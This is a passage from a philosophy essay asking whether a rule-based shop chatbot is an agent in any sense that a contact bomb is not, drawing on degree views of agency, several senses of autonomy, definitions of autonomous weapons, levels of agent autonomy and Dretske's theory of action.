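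People who hold the degree view can mean three things by it. Some may think that everything that has effects has some agency, so the bomb has a little. Others think that things below some threshold have no agency, and things above it have agency to different degrees. Still others think that there are several scales of agency and no single total, so comparing two things requires choosing one scale or a way to combine the scales.

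### If everything has a little

Poole and Mackworth's textbook definition leads naturally to the idea that everything has some agency. If rain and thermostats are both agents because both do something, perhaps they differ only in how much agency they have. Someone who thinks this can answer the bomb objection by saying that a bomb is an agent, and that people who deny this are treating a small amount of agency as none.

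A defender of the view that everything has some amount of agency must say what the amount measures. If it measures effects, the bomb has far more agency than the chatbot, and a forest fire has more than a cat. The defender needs a measure on which the bomb scores low, such as the number of different responses a thing can give. A contact bomb has one, while the shop's if-then chatbot might have forty stored replies. But a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can show ten billion different whole numbers, so by this measure it would be much more of an agent than the chatbot. Flexibility or the pursuit of goals would be a more plausible measure, but the contact bomb seems to score zero on both, and then it isn't true that everything has some agency.

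A defender could compare agency to height. Every person has some height, but not everyone is tall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, describe and adapt a standard account in linguistics on which a person is tall if her height reaches a threshold set by the context. Perhaps a bomb likewise has some agency, but not enough to count as an agent. This would explain why nobody calls it one.

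But the standard for "tall" depends on the comparison group, since a tall six-year-old is not a tall person. If "agent" worked the same way, a contact bomb could count as an agent compared with bricks, and a chatbot could count as one compared with vending machines but not with cats. The defender and the critic might then both be right by different standards, though neither of them thinks so.

Other adjectives have a standard that doesn't move in this way. A towel with a few drops of water on it is slightly wet, and therefore wet. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works like this. If being an agent is like being wet, a bomb with a little agency is an agent, and the defender has to accept the conclusion that made the objection seem strong.

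### Degrees above a floor

A defender who thinks that agency requires some minimum can agree with the critic that the bomb has no agency. Agency can still come in degrees above that minimum, just as objects can have more or less mass although having mass is not itself a matter of degree. AbuMusab takes the point about mass from Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), which argues that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. Lee's earlier commentary on the minds of invertebrates, *Does sentience come in degrees?* (2020), uses the example of a dimmer switch. The light is on even at its dimmest, and it can have many levels of brightness whether the dial turns smoothly or has ten fixed settings.

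A defender of the chatbot's agency can consistently say that agency comes in degrees and that a bomb differs from a chatbot in kind, if the scale has a minimum that the bomb falls below. But then the minimum excludes the bomb, and the degrees don't help answer the critic. The defender still has to say where the minimum is and show that the chatbot is above it, which makes the defender's view a threshold theory with a low threshold.

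Symons and Abumusab come close to accepting this. They object to insisting on one sharp criterion that divides agents from everything else, but they also write that "Lowering the bar can only go so far", and they adopt Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, which a cloud doesn't meet. AbuMusab adds that his own account of social agency has "some minimal conditions", though it is much less restrictive than the threshold accounts he rejects. So he disagrees with Himma and Brey about how high the threshold should be, not about whether there is one.

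AbuMusab's argument from flight has the same result. Insects and birds have very different anatomies and differ greatly in how high, how fast and how long they can fly. He points out that it would be absurd to require hollow bones and a certain wingspan for flight, since that would exclude every insect. He's right, but a stone dropped from a roof also moves quickly through the air, and it doesn't fly even slightly. The example is a good argument against a demanding threshold for flight, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

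AbuMusab also argues that human social abilities evolved gradually, so it would be a mistake to demand a complete set of mental capacities before calling our ancestors social. That too is a reason to lower the threshold, but not to remove it. Flight presumably evolved gradually as well, yet some things, such as stones, lack it entirely.

The floor may also exclude the simplest chatbots. AbuMusab allows that one could defend factory robot arms as minimal agents, but he asserts that Google's search engine isn't even a minimal agent, because it clearly fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. He doesn't defend this assertion at length. If he's right, it's hard to see how the shop's if-then chatbot could qualify, since it also takes typed words and returns stored text that matches them, and it has far less text to choose from.

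### What the teddy bear concedes

AbuMusab's example of a talking teddy bear is the closest he comes to discussing something like a bomb. He rates the bear's greeting as social interaction at a level just above zero, but concludes that the bear isn't a social agent unless it has some other suitable social property. A bear with a language model inside would qualify as a social agent.

This is a threshold for social agency. AbuMusab grants the greeting bear a small amount of social interaction but no social agency. Similarly, he leaves bacteria off his scale of conversational ability, rather than placing them at the bottom, because they can't converse at all. Since he leaves open whether the bear is some simpler kind of agent, he hasn't conceded a threshold for agency in general. But if a small amount of interaction doesn't make the bear slightly a social agent, a defender can't simply assume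 that a small effect on the world makes a bomb slightly an agent.

A thing can also score above zero on a test without having any of the ability being tested. AbuMusab cites an experiment by Ruis and colleagues (2023) on whether language models understand what people imply. For instance, John asks Jane whether she is coming to his party, and Jane answers that she has to babysit. GPT-4 worked out the implied answer 84% of the time, and people did so between about 86% and 92% of the time. Most other models scored between 40% and 68%. If the answer is always yes or no, a tossed coin would get about half of the questions right without understanding any of them. The starting point for the ability on this test is therefore about 50%, which we know only because we know how often guessing succeeds. A measure of agency would need a similar explanation of which score amounts to no agency.

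### Blurred edges

Suppose a toymaker adds phrases to the bear one at a time until, many thousands of phrases later, it can talk about almost anything. No single phrase makes it able to hold a conversation, so it's appropriate that AbuMusab's own standard, a success rate of perhaps 70%, is rough. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't mean that the bear must have started with a little of what it has at the end.

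That doesn't follow, because being vague and coming in degrees are different things. Lee's examples, "tall" and "scientist", are both vague, but one person can be taller than another, while nobody can be "more scientist" than anyone else. A student halfway through a chemistry doctorate may be a borderline scientist, but that gives us no reason to hesitate in saying that her kettle isn't one.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Borderline Consciousness* that some cases of consciousness are indeterminate. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp boundary somewhere along what looks like a continuum. The same four options are available for agency, so someone who dislikes sharp boundaries can accept indeterminate cases instead of concluding that everything is an agent. Lee doubts that sentience could be indeterminate, since a creature that feels barely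 anything still feels something. Borderline cases of agency are easier to accept, because we can be unsure whether a thermostat acts without having to imagine a feeling that is neither present nor absent.

Agency can have a boundary even if that boundary is vague. A contact bomb could be a clear case of a non-agent while a thermostat is a doubtful one. This doesn't require the stronger view, held by some philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention, that everything either has a vague property or lacks it, even where it is indeterminate which.

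Vagueness could help the defender if the if-then chatbot is a borderline agent and the bomb clearly isn't an agent, because the parity form of the objection requires the two to have the same status. But the defender would still have to say what puts the chatbot nearer the border than the bomb. Their conclusion would also be weaker, since saying there's no fact about whether the chatbot is an agent claims less than saying it is a modest agent.

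### Adding up five scores

If agency has several dimensions, a defender may hope to avoid the question of a starting point by comparing scores on all of them. The table below illustrates this approach with Dung's five dimensions. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented and only show how the comparison works.

| Device | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Direct impact | Planning | Intentionality | Total | Total if goal-directedness counts five times |
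|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Thermostat | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| If-then chatbot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Language-model agent | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 26 | 54 |

The bomb gets 8 for direct impact because it can bring down a building. The chatbot gets 0, since Dung doesn't count text that a person has to read and act on. For autonomy, the bomb gets 1 because it can go off without anyone intending it to, whereas the chatbot waits for someone to write to it. The chatbot's 2 for goal-directedness is generous, but if it keeps asking for an order number until the customer provides one, thinking of it as wanting the number helps a little.

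With equal weights, the bomb has more agency than the chatbot and even the thermostat. The chatbot scores higher than the bomb only if goal-directedness counts more than four and a half times as much as each of the other dimensions. At five times, the chatbot leads by 10 to 9. A defender who prefers this result needs a reason for the extra weight other than that it puts the chatbot above the bomb.

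D'Ambrosio and Hedden study this problem for words such as "healthy" and "athletic". One person may have a strong heart and bad knees while another has a weak heart and good knees, and there can be more than one acceptable way to combine these factors when judging overall health. On their account, it is determinately true that one person is healthier only if she ranks higher on every acceptable way of combining them. If both weightings in the table are acceptable, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the chatbot has more agency than the bomb.

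Dung offers a rule that avoids weighting the dimensions. One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. This rule ranks the thermostat above the if-then chatbot, and the language-model agent above both. Oddly, it doesn't rank the language-model agent, the most capable machine in the table, above the bomb, because the bomb scores higher on direct impact.

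The weights also assume that a point on one scale is worth some definite amount on another. Dung describes lower and higher levels on each dimension, which gives us an order but no such exchange rate. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose that several dimensions tell us only the order in which they rank at least three things. Then no method can always turn those orders into a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting some modest-looking requirements:

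- If one thing is higher than another on every dimension, it is higher overall.
- How two things compare overall depends only on how those two score.
- No single dimension always settles the overall order.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it more likely that the dimensions behind words like "healthy" contain more information than an order, or that the overall ranking is incomplete or inconsistent, than that the words are meaningless. The dimensions of agency may be especially hard to combine, because we could measure in hours how far ahead a system plans, while Dung's levels of goal-directedness have no unit. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses another theorem, by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that plausible requirements conflict when some dimensions give only an order and others give quantities.

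AbuMusab runs into the same problem with army ants. He grants that the ants may coordinate some tasks better than people do, but replies that asking whether they are more social wrongly treats sociality as a single dimension. Yet he adds that people probably have far more social agency "overall". That may well be true, but an overall comparison needs a way to combine the dimensions, and he doesn't provide one.

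### A condition of entry

Dung has a better way to deal with the bomb than adding up scores. He considers a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random. It moves and affects things without help, so it might seem to have both autonomy and direct impact. Dung argues that its behaviour has no systematic purpose, and that real independence arguably requires goals to pursue independently. He therefore requires a minimum of goal-directedness before a system can count as an agent or score anything on the other four dimensions.

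This changes the bomb's scores for direct impact and autonomy from 8 and 1 to 0. The language-model agent now scores higher than the bomb on all five dimensions, so it ranks higher however they are weighted. Goal-directedness determines which systems can score above 0, but two systems that have it, such as a cat and a chess program, can still differ on every dimension.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on whether the chatbot deserves its score of 2. A stricter judge would put it with Dung's pocket calculator, which has no goal-directedness, since the rule "if there is no order number, ask again" predicts its behaviour without mentioning any goal. The chatbot's whole row would then be zeros, like the bomb's. A difference of two points on a ten-point scale therefore decides whether the shop's chatbot is an agent at all.

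Some weapons also meet the condition. A homing weapon changes course whenever its target does, so it seeks one result despite many disturbances, which is roughly what Dung means by minimal goal-directedness. A defender who uses this condition to exclude the contact bomb must be ready for critics to raise the homing weapon.

A defender who answers the critic with "the chatbot has more" therefore needs a dimension that matters to agency, on which the chatbot scores above zero and the bomb scores zero. It is easy to find one that separates the two but doesn't matter to agency. For example, the shop's chatbot displays English sentences and a bomb doesn't, but a parking sign also displays them and isn't an agent.

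Goal-directedness and planning are both good candidates for what separates the language-model agent from a contact bomb. The bomb has neither, and it is easy to see why each would matter to whether something acts. Goal-directedness won't separate the agent from a homing weapon, but planning might, because Dung requires a system to have learned which steps are useful for later ones, and engineers gave an ordinary homing weapon its steering rule. The if-then chatbot's only candidate is its persistence about the order number, and a thermostat is more persistent. Its defenders usually name autonomy, but the chatbot scores 0 for that in the table and the bomb scores 1, so they must mean some kind of independence other than running without anyone's deliberate help.

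## Autonomy from the operator, the designer or the environment

"Autonomous" is ambiguous when applied to machines. Spiegel (2024) points out in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers use the word for systems that work without direct human intervention, while many philosophers reserve it for beings that give themselves the rules they act on. A machine could be autonomous in the first sense but not the second. There are also meanings between these two, and someone who defends the chatbot as an agent could have any of them in mind.

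### Running without an operator

By "autonomy", engineers usually mean operator independence, the ability to run without anyone's intervention once started. A selective sea mine has about as much of it as a machine can. Once laid, the mine can lie on the seabed for months with nobody watching it or sending it instructions, until the right kind of ship comes near.

The shop's if-then chatbot is no more autonomous from an operator than the mine is. If a customer's message isn't an intervention, because she isn't in charge of the chatbot, the two are equally autonomous. If it is an intervention, the chatbot is less autonomous, because she means to set it off and no captain means to set off a mine. A language-model agent may work for hours without a new instruction, but the mine goes months without one. The agent does far more in those hours than the mine does in months, but the absence of an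 operator doesn't explain the difference.

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon doubts that AI systems are independent of their operators. Drawing on Richard Alterman, Tollon distinguishes the stage in which people prepare a system from the stage in which it runs. When an error occurs, people take the system back, fix it and restart it, so its competence is the joint product of people and machine. Tollon concludes that we shouldn't call AI systems autonomous when we are talking about their design. But this only shows that people deserve much of the credit for what a system can do. The system can still run without their help, just as a pupil sits an exam alone even though her teachers prepared her and will prepare her again if she fails.

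### Changing without a stimulus

Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as the ability to change state without a stimulus, which is independence from the environment rather than from the operator. A time bomb is autonomous in this sense. The if-then chatbot isn't, but its programmer could change that by adding a rule that prints "Are you still there?" after five minutes of silence. The chatbot would then change state without a stimulus, as a kitchen timer does. If it wasn't an agent before, it is hard to believe that this rule would make it one.

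### What the designer knew

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use "autonomy" differently in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived. A vacuum cleaner that learns where and when dirt tends to appear is more autonomous than one that doesn't, and it cleans better.

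Russell and Norvig illustrate the lack of autonomy with two insects. A dung beetle lays its eggs and then fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to the nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution, which stands in for the designer here, built in the assumption that the ball would still be there. The female sphex wasp, which seems cleverer, stings a caterpillar, drags it to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again. According to Russell and Norvig, she will do this dozens of times without learning that the plan is failing.

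The if-then chatbot resembles the beetle. The chatbot's programmer assumed that anyone who types "refund" wants to read about refunds. A customer who writes "I don't want a refund, I want the other shoe" gets the paragraph on refunds, and if she complains that she never asked for a refund, she gets the same paragraph again. The contact bomb's maker assumed that whatever touches the bomb is a target, so it also explodes when a falling branch hits it.

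Russell and Norvig's phrase about perception seems to require more than sensing. A thermostat and a homing weapon respond to what they sense, but so does the wasp, who senses where her caterpillar is. She supposedly can't change how she responds in the light of experience. The ability to do so is close to what Floridi and Sanders call adaptability, and again only the two language-model systems have any of it, because they can adjust to what happens during a conversation or a task.

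It is less clear whether a language model's training counts as its own experience. In a set of slides, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson depicts an AI "friend" as a huge model derived from human culture, with guardrails that a company designed and trained, and a small memory of the particular user. Bryson calls such a system "by no means autonomous". The relative sizes of these parts are probably right, but most of what we can say also came from the people around us, so a cultural origin isn't enough to show that a system lacks autonomy.

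Russell and Norvig apply "agent" to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it, whether or not it is autonomous. They regard the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Even a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent, they write, though doing so would hardly help us understand it. They treat autonomy as something a good agent should have. A defender of chatbots who borrows their definition and wants to exclude bombs therefore has to add that a thing with no autonomy isn't an agent. Since Russell and Norvig present the beetle and the wasp as lacking autonomy, this addition may also exclude insects.

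### What the wasps actually did

The wasp, at least, may not belong on the list. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that she had gone back to check her burrow every time. Fabre then tried wasps of the same species in another colony. After two or three trials, the first of them seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into her burrow, and her neighbours soon did the same. The version that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous leaves out the second colony.

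Later studies were also mixed. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on several days, and each time the wasp gave up the extra check after four to seven repetitions. In the largest test Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen places. Twelve wasps repeated the check all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five stopped looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

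In the 1950s, Walter Teschner watched another wasp that had dug her burrow on a steep, sandy slope. Six times she put her caterpillar down at the entrance, turned round and failed to grab it in time. The seventh time she held it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

None of this refutes the definition, since a wasp that behaved as the textbook describes would still be relying on evolution's assumptions. But the behavior of real wasps gives us less reason to think that requiring independence from the designer excludes insects. It also shows that one stupid loop is a poor basis for judging a whole system. Some digger wasps that repeat the check up to twenty times also look after several nests at once, inspect each larva, and adjust how many caterpillars they bring it for the rest of the day. A language-model agent that repeats one useless command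 twenty times may likewise be adaptable in the rest of its work.

Keijzer suggests that people love the wasp story partly because it plays on our automatic tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents. The wasp looks like an agent until we see that she is stuck in a loop. Bryson reports a similar effect in a pilot study with a humanoid robot. When people could see more of how the robot worked, they understood it better and thought it less autonomous, although they did not find it less humanlike. Most of us know how a bomb works, but few of us have read a chatbot's code. If impressions of autonomy depend on how much of the mechanism we can see, then our sense that a chatbot is more autonomous than a bomb is weak evidence that it is.

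### Reaching the same end in different conditions

A system is flexible in the relevant sense if it reaches the same end across a wide range of conditions. This is also a kind of independence from the environment, but it is nearly the opposite of the time bomb's. The time bomb's surroundings don't affect what it does, so it explodes on schedule even if everyone has left the building. A thermostat keeps a room at about 20 degrees on both mild and freezing days because it constantly responds to its surroundings.

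The table below compares the eight test devices on operator independence, designer independence and flexibility.

| Device | Does it run without an operator? | Does experience change how it responds? | When does it reach its end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | Yes, once armed | No | Only if the target touches it |
| Time bomb | Yes, once set | No | Only if the target is there at the set time |
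| Selective sea mine | Yes, for months | No | Only if the right kind of ship passes close by |
| Homing weapon | Yes, after launch | No | Whichever way the target turns, within limits |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | In most weather, as long as the boiler works |
| If-then chatbot | Yes, if customers aren't operators | No | Only if the customer uses a word on its list |
| Language-model chatbot with written rules | Yes, if users aren't operators | Yes, within a conversation | With almost any wording of the question |
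| Language-model agent | Yes, for hours at a time | Yes, within a task | Despite many errors and obstacles |

Every machine in the table can run without an operator, so operator independence doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a bomb. The other two columns separate both language-model systems from the contact bomb, but not the if-then chatbot. If its goal is to tell customers about refunds, it fails with anyone who writes "money back" or misspells "refund", whereas a thermostat works in weather that its designer never saw.

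Designer independence and flexibility often go together because, as Russell and Norvig say, learning allows one design to succeed in a vast variety of environments. But a system can have one without the other. The homing weapon is flexible, but engineers gave it all of that flexibility, and it learns nothing. A rat that has learned to turn left for cheese may keep turning left for a while after someone moves the cheese, so its behavior is learned but not flexible.

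Flexibility is more obviously connected with acting. If something reaches the same result by whatever route is open, we can explain its route by the result, as when we say that a cat went round the pond to reach the bird. We can't explain any of a contact bomb's behaviour this way. But the homing weapon, which met the condition of minimal goal-directedness, is also flexible, so a defender needs something more to exclude it.

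The weapon can change course, but it has no other way of reaching a target that goes indoors. A language-model agent that can't install one program may find another, write its own, or do the calculation by hand. This ability to change methods may be the difference the defender needs, though a critic could answer that the agent merely copes with more kinds of obstacle, which is still a difference of degree.

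### Choosing one's own ends

For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous if it gives itself the law it acts on. Spiegel uses the Greek roots to contrast autonomy with being an automaton. Both words begin with *auto*, "self", but "autonomy" adds *nomos*, "law", while "automaton" is connected with movement. An automaton moves by itself according to rules that came from outside. In a looser version of the Kantian idea, an autonomous being chooses its own ends.

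Autonomy in the sense of making one's own laws does not help the defender. The bomb and the if-then chatbot do not choose their own purposes, and a language-model agent still gets its main goals from other people, even if it sets many smaller ones itself. This sense is also too demanding as a test of whether something acts at all, since a cat acts without making its own laws. Philosophers mostly use it to explain moral agency. Spiegel doubts that there is an absolute boundary even here, because learning systems depend less on their programmers than coffee machines do. But a system can be less dependent on its programmers without making its own laws.

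Tollon argues for leaving a closely related sense of autonomy out of the discussion. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman hold that moral agency requires "true" autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how to act, and that only human beings have it. Tollon replies that Johnson's account rests on libertarianism about free will, the view that we have free will and could not have it if earlier events determined our choices. Many philosophers reject this view, and we would probably never discuss machines if we had to settle the dispute about free will first.

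Tollon also thinks the word makes it too easy to assume that whatever is autonomous is also responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, wrote that autonomy and responsibility "go hand in hand". Tollon imagines that someone programs the location of a strike into a military drone, which carries out the strike by itself from take-off, but there are civilians at the location and no terrorists. The drone was autonomous in the engineers' sense, yet we wouldn't hold it responsible, because a human made the mistake.

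Tollon is right that the dispute about bombs doesn't need a theory of free will, since nobody needs one to see that a cat acts. But setting libertarianism aside still leaves the question of whose ends a machine serves. Even if earlier events determine everything we do, some people revise their aims and others just follow orders. Tollon mentions some less metaphysical meanings of autonomy, such as being able to act on one's own aims. That meaning won't persuade a critic of chatbots, who doubts that they have any aims.

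### Are mines autonomous weapons?

Diplomats have had much the same argument, because governments can't regulate autonomous weapons without some agreement on which weapons count as autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compare twelve definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020.

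The definitions differ in roughly the same ways as the philosophers' views. Britain's requires a system that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which in effect requires a mind. The US Defense Department requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has a similar definition. Both amount to independence from the operator. China adds that the weapon must be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations, and France thinks it would most likely learn. Israel's representative objected to describing weapons as "deciding" anything, on the grounds that humans always make the decisions. Peterson and Spahn, who think technologies are passive, would presumably agree.

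The choice of definition has practical effects. France said that lethal autonomous weapons, as it defined them, do not yet exist. Taddeo and Blanchard complain that a government using a definition as demanding as the French or British one can renounce weapons that nobody can build while it develops others that select their own targets.

A selective sea mine fits the wording of both the American and the Red Cross definitions, because it detects a ship, identifies its type and attacks it without human intervention. The Red Cross wanted its definition to cover some existing weapons so that people could examine what makes them acceptable or unacceptable, and nothing in its wording excludes mines. The Defense Department's directive does exclude them, but only by listing mines among the weapons to which it doesn't apply. That exclusion may be sensible in a directive, since governments have separate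 rules for mines, but it doesn't explain why a mine isn't autonomous.

Taddeo and Blanchard call a machine automatic if its actions are settled in advance and it only reacts to a trigger, without pursuing a goal. They put landmines in this group. An automated machine has a goal and adjusts its actions in response to feedback. An autonomous machine can also change its internal states without the direct intervention of another agent. They treat learning as an optional feature of autonomous weapons, which can follow written rules instead.

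The distinction is useful, but one of their own examples raises a problem for it. To show that an autonomous weapon need not learn, they describe a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that responds by firing at it. The weapon they describe is very like a landmine with a better sensor. They could reply that the weapon has the goal of stopping the object and the landmine has no goal, but the description doesn't show this. If the weapon missed, corrected its aim and fired again, we would have some reason to attribute a goal to it. But then its flexibility would distinguish it from the mine, not its ability to operate alone.

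The UN talks have settled on something closer to the American approach. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), characterises such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The UN's disarmament office lists a further version from June 2026 (UNODA, 2026), and the group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

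The December wording probably excludes a contact mine, which can't identify anything. It doesn't seem to exclude a mine that can tell a warship from a ferry, unless "identify" and "select" mean more than sorting signals by a fixed rule. The political scientist Heather Roff had already complained that "select" was unclear in the American definition, because it might or might not include detecting the target. Whether the shop's chatbot selects its replies and the mine selects its ships depends on whether following a fixed rule counts as selecting.

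### Permission and ability

Developers of AI agents have their own scales of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, which they name after the user's role, and illustrate them with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

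1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page when asked.
2. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
3. As a consultant, she gives advice and preferences while the agent does the planning and the work.
4. As an approver, she only deals with obstacles, for instance by supplying a password or agreeing to a risky step.
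5. As an observer, she can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise affect what it does.

The model, the tools and the request are the same at all five levels. Developers can move an agent from the first level to the fifth by letting it do more alone, without giving it any new ability. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

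They separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to cover machines. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. So in their terms, showing that a chatbot has more autonomy than a bomb wouldn't show that it has more agency.

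The levels measure ability as well as permission. At the fifth and highest level, an agent has to make long plans and get around obstacles on its own. Without that requirement, a sea mine would belong at this level, since the crew that laid it can only watch and may not even have an off switch.

Ability also affects the result of the test that Feng and colleagues suggest. A tester first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at the fifth level. If it doesn't, the tester gives approvals, then advice, and then more help, until it succeeds. A result below the fifth level can therefore mean that the agent is free to work alone but isn't good enough, or that it is very capable but its developers make it stop and ask before every step.

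*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* uses a different scale, based on how far the model controls the program around it. At the bottom, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues, who devised this version of the scale, stress that people give up more control at each level. But some coding agents write and run new programs and have to ask the user before running each one. Such an agent has the ability that defines the top level, while its user keeps a good deal of control. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would be well below the top.

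Many coding agents let the user decide how often they must ask for approval. If she turns off these requests, the agent has more autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense, though its model and tools are the same. It would be very strange if changing this setting turned something that was not an agent into one.

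## Does it matter who wrote the rules?

Critics who call a chatbot "pre-programmed" usually mean that its behaviour belongs to whoever fixed its responses in advance. On this view, if the shop's if-then chatbot tells a customer that she has ninety days to return her shoes when she has thirty, the programmer made the mistake, just as the maker of a contact bomb killed the person who touched it. The objection would still apply if the chatbot ran for years without an operator, because it concerns where the rules came from. It does not seem to apply to language models, since nobody wrote their rules line by line.

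The philosopher Fred Dretske developed a detailed theory of this kind. He held that a thing acts only when its own learning, not a designer's work, explains why it responds as it does.

### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske uses a computer mouse to illustrate the difference between two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets something off, as moving the mouse makes the cursor move. A structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. Here the structuring cause is the hardware and the programming, without which moving the mouse would not move the cursor.

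Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the thermostat in his house as an example. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heating. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heating rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does that because somebody connected it to the heating, and making that connection is the structuring cause.

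When a contact bomb explodes, the touch is the triggering cause and the maker's work is the structuring cause. The victim may have triggered the bomb himself, perhaps by opening a door, but nobody would conclude that he blew himself up. We attribute the explosion to the person who arranged for a touch to cause it, which may be why it seems natural to attribute a pre-programmed machine's behaviour to its maker.

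Dretske thought that people's reasons are structuring causes too. When a woman raises her arm, signals in her nerves explain why it went up at that moment. Her reasons explain why that state of her brain produces that movement and not some other. For reasons to do this, he argued, learning must have made the connection. As Butlin sets out the theory, something a system does is an action only if:

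1. The system has an internal state that goes with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it good to eat, and gradually comes to connect that state with pecking. This happens because the state occurs when red pellets are present. Pecking in response to a state that occurred with gravel would not have been rewarded. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, and that being in it amounts to believing that some are there. The pecking is then an action in his sense, because a thought controls it.

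A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold, but it didn't learn to turn on the heating when in that state. In a 1999 paper on the origins of agency, Dretske uses the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant that changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. The plant didn't learn to do this either.

In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn. Language models are an obvious problem for the claim, because they are artificial and their abilities come from something that at least resembles learning.

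*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, questions whether the learning has to come before the wiring. A system can acquire a new state that represents something, but a state it already has can also come to represent something. A maker could therefore build a machine with states that represent nothing when it leaves the factory but will predictably come to represent something later. If that is right, a theory much like Dretske's could allow a machine to start out fully wired and still end up with thoughts that control what it does.

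### Ludwig's objections

Ludwig doubts that asking why someone did something means asking about her distant past. Suppose we are convinced that a woman came into existence, fully grown, five minutes ago. She opens a window and explains that she wanted some fresh air. We would accept her explanation, but on Dretske's account we couldn't, because she has no history of learning to open windows.

Butlin accepts this sort of consequence. He holds that a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to believe. If the swampman saw a house and walked over to ask for a towel, we would have to say that he hadn't yet done anything, even though anyone else who did the same would have acted.

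Ludwig's next objection is that one belief can lead to almost any behaviour. If a man believes that you have insulted him, he may do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or start planning your downfall, depending on his other beliefs and desires. Next week he may do something else. Dretske's theory explains why a state causes the behaviour that it came to cause through learning, but not why the same state later causes something quite different. This is a much bigger problem for people than for a bird that pecks at pellets.

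Dretske could say that learning gives a state a flexible role alongside other states, instead of connecting it to one movement. Ludwig doubts that any coherent account of learning could explain how this happens. Language models are some evidence that it can happen, because training adjusts a vast number of connections together, so the effect of any one internal state depends heavily on the rest. But Ludwig also asks how learning could respond to what a state is about when only the stimuli that reach the system can affect learning. Language models don't answer this question, because their training exposes them to text about pellets and never to the pellets themselves.

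His deepest objection is that the bird's visual state comes to represent red pellets too late for this to explain the pecking. On Dretske's account, the state represents pellets only after learning has connected it to pecking. By then it already causes pecking, so the fact that it represents pellets can't explain why it does. The connection formed because the state used to occur when pellets were present. Similarly, if a school hires a teacher because she speaks Welsh, her Welsh explains why she got the job, but her being the teacher hired for her Welsh does not.

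Ludwig also puts this as a short argument. Let B be the fact that the state causes some movement, and let D be the fact that it went with pellets. Dretske's account of representation implies that

B because (B because D).

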